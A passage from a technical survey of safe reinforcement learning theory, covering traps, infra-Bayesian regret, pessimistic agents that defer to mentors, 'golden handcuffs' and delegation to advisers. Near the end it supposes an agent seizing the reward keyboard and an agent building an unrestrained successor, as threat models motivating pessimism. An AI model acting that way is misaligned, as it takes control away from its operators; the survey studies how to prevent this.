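where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The best earlier result grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, and ignoring everything except $T$, this reduces total regret from 10,000 to 1,000. For bandits whose laws depend linearly on a list of unknown parameters, the bound now grows in proportion to the number of parameters rather than its square. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the episodic setting.

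These bounds don't help with traps. Each episode starts afresh, so a fatal action loses at most the reward from the rest of that episode. If the real world contained a permanent trap, the theorem would still hold but would guarantee nothing. A true model has to fit the environment after every history, including those in which the agent has already fallen into the trap and every action yields a reward of 0. Any true model must therefore allow a reward of 0 for every action, so the reward it guarantees is 0 from the start.

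### The first move to heaven or hell

The earlier pair of environments with two doors shows how much regret a trap can make unavoidable. One door leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the other to a reward of 0 in every round, and the two environments disagree about which is which. If the agent chooses the left door with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$ in the environment where the left door leads to heaven and $p$ in the other. Its worst-case regret is

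$$\max(p,\,1-p) \ge \tfrac12 ,$$

and it achieves 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. An agent that doesn't randomize has a regret of 1 in one of the environments. These numbers are the same for every $\gamma$, because a longer life also means a longer stay in hell.

An agent with a prior chooses according to its weights. If it gives a weight of 0.9 to the environment where heaven is on the left, it goes left. Its average regret is then 0.1, because its regret is 0 if heaven is on the left and 1 if heaven is on the right. Lowering the weight from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the agent's choice, and the agent can never correct a wrong choice. If the agent can also earn 0.6 a round by staying outside, it stays when the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise goes through the door it prefers.

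Some classes with traps are learnable. Suppose a sign outside the doors shows which one leads to heaven, and reading it takes one round. An agent that reads the sign first has regret of at most $1-\gamma$ in either environment, which tends to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1. Kosoy notes that people often learn about dangers indirectly like this, but that checking whether a given prior allows it is computationally hard in general.

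### Optimality without learning

Kosoy thinks that when a prior contains traps and isn't learnable, the only natural requirement left is that the agent's policy be at least approximately optimal for its prior. Such a policy exists whether or not the prior is learnable, since the agent only has to maximize $V(\pi)$. For a prior with a weight of 0.9 on the left door, the optimal policy is to go left, but the theory doesn't guarantee that this will turn out well. Kosoy accepts that an agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior, and so can't learn about every conceivable opportunity.

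An advantage of optimality over regret is that it does not depend on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. When the two environments have equal weight, the best worst-case regret is 1/2. The designer could replace them with a single environment in which a fair coin decides beforehand which door leads to heaven. Both doors are then worth 0.5, so the agent has no regret whichever it picks. The agent's situation is the same in both descriptions, and so are its optimal policies.

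However, finding the optimal policy can take an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy has therefore suggested a simpler approach, in which each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true. At first, the agent takes only actions that every hypothesis lists as safe. If what it learns rules out some hypotheses, more actions may qualify as safe, and it can explore more widely. This makes the agent optimistic where mistakes do little harm and pessimistic where they do serious harm. Kosoy presents the approach as a research direction, and questions about its regret bounds are still open. It would work only if some hypotheses let the agent learn about a danger without being exposed to it, and the designer decides whether they do.

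### A stove that turns things to gold

Testing a hypothesis can do too much harm to be worthwhile, even if no single act does lasting damage. Matolcsi describes a law under which a stove burns the agent at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ times and then turns things to gold. For an agent with a lifespan of 1,000 rounds, that limit is 500 burns, so the agent would have to spend half its life touching a hot stove to find out whether the law is true.

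Let a round be worth 0.5 if the agent leaves the stove alone, 0 if it gets burned and 1 if it makes gold. With discounting, the burns account for about 39 percent of the total weight. An agent that runs the test gets about 0.61 if the law is true. If the law is false, it leaves the stove alone after the last burn and gets about 0.30. Never touching the stove yields 0.5. Refusing the test therefore risks a regret of about 0.11, and running it risks about 0.20. A lifespan of 10,000 rounds doesn't help because the number of burns rises to 5,000. However long it lives, a weighted agent runs the test only if it gives the law a probability above about 0.65.

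If the law instead specified 10,000 burns for every agent, testing would cause only a small loss for agents that live long enough. For an agent with a lifespan of a million rounds, the burns would take up about 1 percent of the total weight, and the loss from testing would be 0.005. Matolcsi concludes that laws may not refer to $\gamma$, since allowing this would undermine learnability.

This restriction keeps the theorem true but does little for any particular agent. An agent that lives 1,000 rounds faces the same 500 burns whether its designer wrote the number as 500 or as half the agent's lifespan. The theorem only shows that a fixed number of burns would matter little to agents that live much longer.

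### False promises in Morse code

An agent can also lose a lot without any trap if the real world isn't in its hypothesis class. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent chooses between X, which adds nothing to its loss, and Y, which adds 1. It then sees a 0 or a 1, and each 1 it sees adds another 10. Its choices don't affect what it sees, so it should always choose X.

A Bayesian agent that is certain its actions have no such influence chooses X if its hypotheses allow every sequence of observations. Now suppose its prior also includes hypotheses on which choosing Y brings more 0s. The 0s and 1s spell out, in Morse code, a promise of 1,000 rounds of 0s if the agent chooses Y until round 1,000. The agent does so but doesn't get the reward. It then receives a new message with an apology and a promise of 10,000 rounds of 0s if it chooses Y until round 10,000.

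The agent keeps believing these messages if its prior gives enough weight to an honest version of each promise and very little to any other source of Morse code. Each broken promise refutes one hypothesis, but the hypothesis about the next promise is still available. In round $t$, the agent compares a certain loss of 1 with a chance of one half of avoiding a loss of 10 at around round $10t$. It accepts the loss as long as $5\gamma^{9t} > 1$, which holds until about

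$$t = \frac{\ln 5}{9(1-\gamma)} \approx \frac{0.18}{1-\gamma}.$$

It therefore chooses Y for about 18 percent of its lifespan, or 179,000 rounds out of a million. Longer-lived agents waste the same share.

None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, because each concerns a reward that arrives by a fixed round and lasts for a fixed time. The class is learnable, and the agent would do well in any environment in the class. But an environment where none of the rewards arrives as predicted is outside the class, and the agent's behavior there depends on the prior weights it gives its hypotheses, however long it runs.

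An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake. Suppose some of its laws require Murphy to make such promises and keep them, and no law with much weight requires him to send messages without keeping his word. An unconstrained Murphy would show the agent 1s, so when the agent sees Morse code, it concludes that one of the laws about honest promises binds Murphy, and it chooses Y.

Matolcsi suspects that a prior favoring simple hypotheses would avoid this, since it should give similar weight to the hypothesis that choosing X brings the reward. There is some evidence for this in pure prediction, where Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor learns that every second bit is 0, even if the other bits follow no computable pattern. Messages in the other bits therefore can't keep it from learning this forever. It is an open question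 whether the predictor also learns the right probability when every second bit is 0 only 80 percent of the time, and Matolcsi is unsure whether the result extends to agents that act.

### Touching the hot stove after good luck

Infra-Bayesianism was meant to let an agent learn a simple rule, such as that a hot stove burns, while remaining ignorant of nearly everything else. Matolcsi argues that low regret doesn't quite guarantee this. In his example, an agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything it can't model. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its laws explains this luck, which is worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so the agent can now touch the stove and still have low regret.

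A small example from Kosoy's reply shows why. Each round, the agent sees either $p$, which carries no loss, or $q$, which carries a loss of 1. It then takes either action $a$, which adds no loss, or action $b$, which adds 0.1. Its only law places no constraint on what it sees. If the agent always takes $a$, Murphy shows $q$ every time, and it loses 1 a round. A second policy takes $b$ after seeing $p$ and $a$ otherwise. Murphy could make the agent take $b$ only by showing $p$, which would reduce its loss by 1 and add back only 0.1. He therefore still shows $q$ every time, and the worst case remains a loss of 1 a round. Both policies are optimal under the law, although the second needlessly loses 0.1 whenever the agent sees $p$.

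More informative laws rule out some of these mistakes. The agent from the earlier example loses 1 by choosing Y and 10 by seeing a 1. Suppose it chooses Y whenever the 1s so far have appeared in exactly those rounds whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1, which is about 61 percent of rounds. We then add a law under which every fourth and every ninth observation must be 0. Without exploiting the mistake, Murphy can show a 1 in two thirds of rounds, for an average loss of 6.67. If he follows the pattern instead, the agent loses 6.08 from the 1s and another 1 from choosing Y, for a total of 7.08. The mistake now adds 0.41 to the worst-case loss, so an agent with low regret against this law can't make it.

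The agent therefore needs laws that account for most of its good luck. Matolcsi considers a law on which the stove burns and the agent loses at most $c$ on average from everything else. The difficulty is choosing the period for the average. If the law requires, say, at least 35 good observations in every 100, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations eventually violates it, and the same happens for any other fixed period. If the average covers the agent's whole life, the law has to refer to $\gamma$, just like the law about gold.

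Kosoy replied that Matolcsi had misread the agent's behavior. The agent would touch the stove to explore, because under some hypotheses touching it is occasionally good, and no agent can learn without exploring. She compared this to early experiments with chemicals, which may have looked foolish but led to fertilizers, medicines and plastics. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already been burned many times. He found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee, even if this might be unavoidable.

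Kosoy agreed that low regret alone doesn't keep the agent away from the stove. But she expects a natural learning algorithm to pick a hypothesis that fits the observations and follow a sensible optimal policy for it. Such an algorithm touches the stove only if some plausible hypothesis makes touching it worthwhile. Her argument addresses how agents are likely to behave, but it doesn't guarantee that a low-regret agent will avoid the stove.

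To find one, she defined a robustly optimal policy as the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added to the law. In her example, noise makes $p$ appear now and then even if Murphy never chooses it, so an agent that takes $b$ after $p$ does worse. Always taking $a$ is then the only robustly optimal policy. She proposed requiring a learning algorithm to converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true law.

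Kosoy withdrew the proposal in the same comment, saying it "makes no sense". A vague law and a more detailed one can both be true, and in general no policy is optimal for both. For instance, the world may fit both the law of complete ignorance and a law under which taking $b$ makes $p$ appear. Always taking $a$ is best under the first law, but under the second it is worth losing 0.1 to avoid a loss of 1. She then considered requiring only that the agent converge to a robustly optimal policy for some more detailed version of the true law. But this would allow the wasteful policy again, because taking $b$ after $p$ is robustly optimal for some such version.

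The waste disappears if the law specifies that the agent's actions don't affect what it sees. To express this, the theory would have to limit what Murphy can observe. Kosoy guessed that the requirement would be consistent if the agent could also randomize without Murphy seeing the result. But the theory then couldn't represent at least some problems in which others predict the agent's choice, and it was designed to handle such problems.

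She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the hot stove sometimes. If its prior is rich enough, it can never establish that the stove always burns, because touching it might bring some benefit elsewhere. An agent with a perfect model of its environment could rule out that possibility, but it would never be surprised by good luck.

Kosoy and Matolcsi also disagree about whether a suitable set of laws exists. Matolcsi doubts that theory can identify one that is detailed enough to explain most good luck and still small enough for a realistic agent. Kosoy finds it natural to assume that a rich and manageable prior exists, and cites the success of fairly simple deep learning algorithms across many fields.

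### An implementation without lasting consequences

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but only its corners can determine the worst case, so the program stores a finite list of corners, each with its scale and offset. Each round, it calculates the worst-case value of each policy in a list of candidates, follows the best one and updates the corners. The update never creates new corners, which keeps the calculation manageable.

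The researchers chose by hand the hypotheses for each problem and which uncertainties to treat as a weighted mixture or as a union. In the earlier example of two slot machines whose payout probabilities are reset before every pull, the pessimist always plays the second machine, so its regret against the best choice in the true environment is at most 0.3 a pull, reached when the machines pay 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian's regret can reach 0.5 a pull, when the machines pay 0.3 and 0.8, but only if its prior favors the first machine.

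The experiment with safe and risky worlds better shows how much an agent loses by being cautious. The table shows the 95th percentile of total regret, which only the worst 5 percent of runs exceed.

| Agent | 99 percent of worlds risky | 99 percent of worlds safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 144 | 40 |
| Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 144 | 4.8 |
| Thompson sampling, correct prior | 125 | 6.8 |
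| Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1 percent risky | 960 | not applicable |
| Thompson sampling, prior of 1 percent risky | 950 | not applicable |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the dangerous machine has a 1 percent chance of losing the agent 1,000. Each pull of that machine then adds 9.6 to expected regret, so a regret of 960 means that the misinformed Bayesian played it in every round.

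Aryal and colleagues call this a trap bandit, but it has no trap in the sense used here, because the agent faces the same two machines after losing 1,000 as it did before. That loss is impossible in a safe world, so a Bayesian agent that suffers it knows the world is risky and can act on this knowledge for the rest of the run. Both worlds satisfy bandit laws, so an agent that held them as a weighted mixture would learn which one it was in, given enough time. If it started out 99 percent sure that the world was risky and already knew which machine was better, testing that machine would be worthwhile only in runs of roughly 240,000 rounds or more. In a run of 100 rounds, the agent's behavior depends almost entirely on its prior.

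The agent also faced a version of Newcomb's problem, in which it can take an opaque box alone or take both that box and a transparent box containing \$1. The opaque box contains \$10 if a predictor has already guessed that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box is worth $10\alpha$ on average and taking both is worth $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose optimally, taking one box above this threshold and both below it.

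This result shows that the program can handle an environment that responds to the agent's policy. It is not evidence about learning or the value of pessimism, because the researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against.

All of these problems are stateless, meaning no action changes what the agent can do or earn in later rounds. The experiments therefore can't show how an infra-Bayesian agent would behave in front of the two doors. The researchers list multi-step decisions as future work and have begun some of that work.

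## A pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor

An agent that can't risk testing a danger may still learn about it by watching someone else. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter design a pessimistic agent that sometimes lets a mentor act in its place. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designer already trusts. The agent learns from what the mentor does and what happens next.

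### Which models count

The agent starts with a prior over a countable class of world-models, which are hypotheses about its environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It applies the maxmin rule only to its most probable models. After a history $h$, these form the smallest set $\mathcal{M}^\beta(h)$ whose total posterior weight exceeds a share $\beta$ that the designer has chosen:

$$\pi^\beta \in \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta(h)} V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

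In the earlier example, the left machine gives a reward of 0.1 a round and the right machine gives 0.9, unless playing it ends all reward. Suppose the agent assigns a posterior weight of 0.04 to the threat and 0.96 to the ordinary model.

| $\beta$ | Models in the set | Worst case, left | Worst case, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.9 | Right |
| 0.97 | Ordinary and threat | 0.1 | 0 | Left |

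The threat determines the agent's choice once $\beta$ reaches 0.96, the weight of the ordinary model. A Bayesian with the same weights would value the right machine at about 0.86 and play it.

In a larger class, any model with a weight above $1-\beta$ is included in the set. A model with a lower weight is also included if enough other models have even lower weights.

Learning can bring a threat into the set. Suppose a third model starts with a weight of 0.5, the ordinary model with 0.48 and the threat with 0.02. With $\beta = 0.97$, the threat is left out because the first two models cover 0.98. If the left machine's payments then rule out the third model, the ordinary model's weight rises to 0.96 and the threat's to 0.04. The ordinary model alone no longer covers $\beta$, so the threat enters the set and the agent begins to obey it.

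The agent repeats the whole calculation every round and considers only future rewards. It keeps no offsets, so it can abandon its plans, as the maxmin agent did after the red light.

### When the agent asks

The agent also has a prior over the policies its mentor might be following, and updates it whenever the mentor acts. Each round, it draws one world-model $\hat\nu$ and one mentor policy $\hat\pi$ at random according to its current beliefs. It lets the mentor act if

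$$V_{\hat\nu}^{\hat\pi}(h)\ >\ \max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta(h)} V_\nu^\pi(h)\ +\ Z,$$

where $Z$ is a positive random number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan. It also asks whenever its best worst case is 0.

Suppose $\beta = 0.97$, so that the agent plays the left machine and its worst case is 0.1. It considers two mentors equally likely, one who always plays left and one who always plays right. It can ask only if it draws the ordinary model and the mentor who plays right, which happens with probability $0.96\times0.5 = 0.48$. That mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.8 more than the agent's worst case, and $Z$ is below 0.8 with probability 0.4. The agent therefore asks in about 19 percent of rounds.

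If the mentor then plays the right machine and receives 0.9, this refutes the threat, which predicted a reward of 0. The agent would never have ruled out the threat on its own. Now that only the ordinary model is left, the agent plays the right machine itself from then on.

If the mentor plays left instead, the agent learns only that its mentor plays left. The odds between the two world-models don't change, since both predicted the same reward. The agent no longer expects to gain anything by asking, so it stops and plays left forever.

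A mentor who rarely plays the right machine eventually refutes a false threat, but this can take a very long time. If the agent knows that its mentor plays the right machine with probability 1 in 1,000, it expects the mentor to earn 0.1008 a round, barely more than its own 0.1. The agent then asks only about once in 2,600 rounds, so the mentor first plays the right machine after about 2.6 million rounds on average.

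### How well the agent does

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's in the true environment in the limit, and the probability of asking tends to zero. Both results require the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, which is a mild assumption if the hypothesis classes are as broad as AIXI's. They also require the true rewards to stay above some positive number, although the agent must still consider a reward of 0 possible. A designer who controls the rewards could arrange this by never giving a reward below 0.01. The agent's worst case is then 0 only finitely many times.

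The proof considers any pair of a world-model and a mentor policy whose weights don't shrink to zero. If such a pair kept predicting more reward than the agent was getting, the agent would keep asking the mentor. The mentor's actions would then test the prediction, and the agent would either refute the pair or learn to get as much reward by itself.

These results give no rate, so there is no limit on how long the agent may take. Like asymptotic optimality, they ignore losses the agent can no longer recover, because they compare the agent with what the mentor could still achieve from the agent's current position.

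The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however close $\beta$ is to 1. For more complicated worlds, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ should exploit many of these patterns.

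### Threats that work as a safeguard

The agent's main safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. An event $E$ is any set of histories ending in an action, such as those in which a machine has just released a toxic gas. The designer doesn't have to know about $E$ or be able to describe it. By the theorem, the probability that the agent never makes $E$ happen for the first time, leaving aside actions that the mentor chooses, is at least

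$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Here $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$, a conditional threat against causing $E$. This model behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and then gives reward 0 forever.

As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If the weight of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, the agent's set includes it, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst case of 0. Either some other action has a better worst case and the agent takes it, or every action has a worst case of 0 and the agent asks its mentor. In either case, the agent never causes $E$ by itself.

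The proof also has to show that the weight of $\mu_E$ is unlikely to fall too far. Misleading observations can temporarily reduce the weight of the truth, and the weight of $\mu_E$ falls with it. But the inverse of the truth's weight has a constant expected value over time, so by an inequality due to Joseph Doob, the chance that the truth's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same inverse weight in its proofs and gives conditions under which the truth's weight tends to 1. That would remove the safeguard here, but it can't happen while $E$ remains untried.

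If $\mu_E$ starts with little weight, the agent must be very pessimistic for the bound to keep the chance of failure low. With a prior weight of one in a million, the designer has to set $\beta$ to 0.99999999 to keep that chance below 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, which should give the truth, and $\mu_E$ with it, much more weight by the time the agent takes over.

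The model class also has to contain $\mu_E$. If it contains every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, it contains $\mu_E$ for every event that a program can recognize with little enough time and memory. The theorem's guarantee does not cover a catastrophe that is too complicated for the models to recognize.

The same kind of hypothesis kept AIXI on a bad policy under the dogmatic prior. If $E$ is the event of taking an action that some policy $\pi$ never takes, $\mu_E$ is exactly the twin of the true environment from Leike's thesis. The threat stopped AIXI from finding something better, whereas here it stops the agent from doing something worse. The same hypothesis can have either effect, depending on whether the feared act is harmful and whether the mentor is willing to try it.

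A broad class contains threats against many kinds of events, so a designer doesn't need to choose one policy to protect. Many of these threats conflict, and almost any action is unprecedented in some respect, if only because it is the first action in round 1,000. If the agent's set contains enough of these threats, every action has a worst case of 0. A maxmin agent over AIXI's whole class was indifferent at this point, but this agent defers to its mentor.

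Cohen and Hutter also prove that if a program can recognize, with little computation, actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one tends to zero as $\beta$ tends to 1. They hope that pessimism will discourage an agent from seizing control of its own rewards. Suppose an operator types the rewards into a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever someone types, and in another it is the operator's satisfaction. The two models agree until the agent takes over the keyboard, so a Bayesian agent could gain by taking it over to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set values the takeover at no more than its value under the second model, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim that it settles the matter.

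### What the agent gives up

The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. If the mentor has never cured a certain disease, there is a model in which curing it ends all reward. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every simple catastrophe will also avoid many simple successes, unless the mentor achieves them first. Lowering $\beta$ lets the agent try new things, but the same cutoff applies to dangerous ones. The weight of a model in which an event ends all reward depends on how simple the event is to describe, and a disaster may be no simpler to describe than a cure.

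The guarantee also covers only the final step of an event. In the coin example, suppose an observer is deciding whether the tosses are fair or slightly biased toward heads, and let $E$ be the event that the observer becomes 99 percent sure of the bias. $E$ would have only a small chance of ever happening if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen when the agent makes most of them, whatever $\beta$ is. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the theorem implies that the agent is very unlikely to trigger $E$ itself, so the mentor must nearly always trigger it. The agent builds up a surplus of heads, and a fair toss by the mentor then completes the event.

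### Golden handcuffs

A more recent agent gets similar protection without taking a minimum. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give a Bayesian agent a universal mixture that includes a large negative reward, $-L$, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could receive $-L$ if it does.

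In the example with two machines, suppose the threat is that playing right brings $-L$ in every later round. Before this change, an ordinary Bayesian avoided the right machine only if it gave the threat a probability above 8/9. With $L = 999$, it avoids the machine if that probability is above about 0.0008. The designer has made the agent more cautious by making the imagined disaster worse. Under the maxmin rule, the agent was more cautious because its choice did not depend on how improbable the disaster was.

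The agent follows its Bayesian policy unless the value of that policy falls to −1 or below, when a mentor acts instead. With $L = 999$, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger this. A mentor also takes over at random for stretches of rounds that slowly get longer over time. The chance that a stretch begins in round $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10 percent in round 1,000 and 1 percent in round one million. These stretches let a mentor refute false threats even when the agent sees no reason to ask.

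Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ rounds, the agent's prospects are close to or better than those the best mentor would have from the agent's current position. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, but the bound on the number of exceptions also contains constants that grow with $L$.

For safety, they measure an event $E$ by $K(E)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize it. If

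$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the Bayesian policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does. The proof again uses threats. For every program that scans the history and stops when it recognizes something new, the mixture includes an environment that pays $-L$ forever from that moment. An event that takes ten more bits to describe requires an $L$ about 1,000 times as large. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one has no chance of failure and doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. It also offers some protection after the first occurrence, because the second or third occurrence of a simple event is itself a simple event.

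The agent never observes a reward of $-L$ as long as the assumptions hold, so nobody can tell from its experience whether the designer chose $L$ well. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that a larger $L$ makes the agent more conservative, and that designers would need experiments to find out whether a useful compromise exists. They also concede that the agent can't achieve some harmless results that its mentors can't, and suggest using more adventurous mentors if designers can verify that they are safe. The guarantee depends on mentors never causing the catastrophe, even when they take over a situation that other policies have created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop it.

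Like AIXI, the agent cannot be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen note that they could also keep all modeled rewards between 0 and 1 and assign $-L$ only when a program stops producing rewards. This would be a case of the pessimistic value that Wyeth and Hutter proposed for missing probability.

### An adviser who avoids traps

The results so far compare agents with their mentors, which is a low standard when the mentor is poor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) obtained a guarantee relative to the best possible policy, for worlds that may contain traps. This guarantee requires stronger assumptions about the mentor, whom she calls the adviser.

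Her agent has $N$ hypotheses about a world with finitely many states and actions. In each round, it either acts or delegates the choice to the adviser and watches. In every state, the adviser must avoid actions that destroy long-term value and must take an optimal action with a probability above some positive $\epsilon$. If no action destroys long-term value, even an adviser who chooses completely at random qualifies, so an agent that always delegated could do poorly forever.

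Each hypothesis describes both the world and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent plans by Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis at regular intervals. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would never take that action under any one of the hypotheses it still considers. If so, the action might be a trap, and the agent delegates to the adviser. The agent is therefore pessimistic about traps but not about ordinary rewards.

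Delegation solves the earlier problem of the two doors. Each door is a trap under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates to the adviser. The adviser goes through the door to heaven, and the agent has no regret.

The agent can also learn from the adviser's caution. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the right machine is a trap or that it is safe and better than the left one. If the machine is safe, the adviser plays it at least one time in ten. After 50 delegations in which the adviser has only played left, the agent's probability that the right machine is safe falls to about 0.5 percent, even though nobody has played it. Cohen and Hutter's agent can't learn this way because its beliefs about the world and about its mentor are separate, so its mentor's avoidance of the right machine is no evidence about what the machine would do.

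Kosoy's agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. Without this step, a hypothesis with a tiny probability could keep the agent delegating for a very long time. The agent may discard the true hypothesis, but the chance of that is at most $\eta(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and $\eta = 0.001$, it is at most 0.9 percent.

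If the designer chooses $\eta$ to suit the discount factor $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the agent's regret is at most

$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\tfrac1\epsilon+|\mathcal{A}|\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how costly recoverable mistakes can be. If the agent's lifespan is 10,000 times longer, the bound on its average regret is ten times smaller. The number of delegations grows only about tenfold, because each one provides information and there are only $N$ hypotheses to distinguish. Doubling $N$ nearly triples the bound on regret.

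The agent relies on its designer to rule out untrustworthy advisers. Every hypothesis in the class must describe a world in which the adviser avoids all the traps. If the real adviser avoids a safe machine out of habit, the second condition fails, and the agent may conclude that the machine is a trap and never play it.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Kosoy's bound depends on there being finitely many states, so a long-lived agent could eventually ask about all of them. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) allow infinitely many states, because a real agent probably never sees exactly the same state twice. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. This is stricter than the comparison in the 2020 paper, because any reward the agent loses by falling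 into a trap still counts against it.

Their agent asks for help when its state is too different from those it knows. It starts with no knowledge of the world, but it can measure the distance between states. It assumes that what it learned in one state applies to nearby ones, though less reliably as the distance grows. Under this assumption and standard conditions on the class of policies, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the average regret per round and the frequency of asking for help tend to zero.

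The assumption about distance partly replaces the prior that the other agents used. It excludes worlds in which an imperceptible change turns a safe action into a fatal one, and the agent can't test the assumption without risking the fatal action. The assumption also makes learning slow when states have many dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, the bound on total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound over a million rounds is about 32,000 in one dimension and 534,000 in ten.

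A capable mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere, and each round it either follows this policy or abstains. If its situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret tends to zero, though the bound again gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows. This approach suits problems where doing nothing is safe, unlike an operation in progress, where a surgeon can ask a colleague for help but can't just stop.
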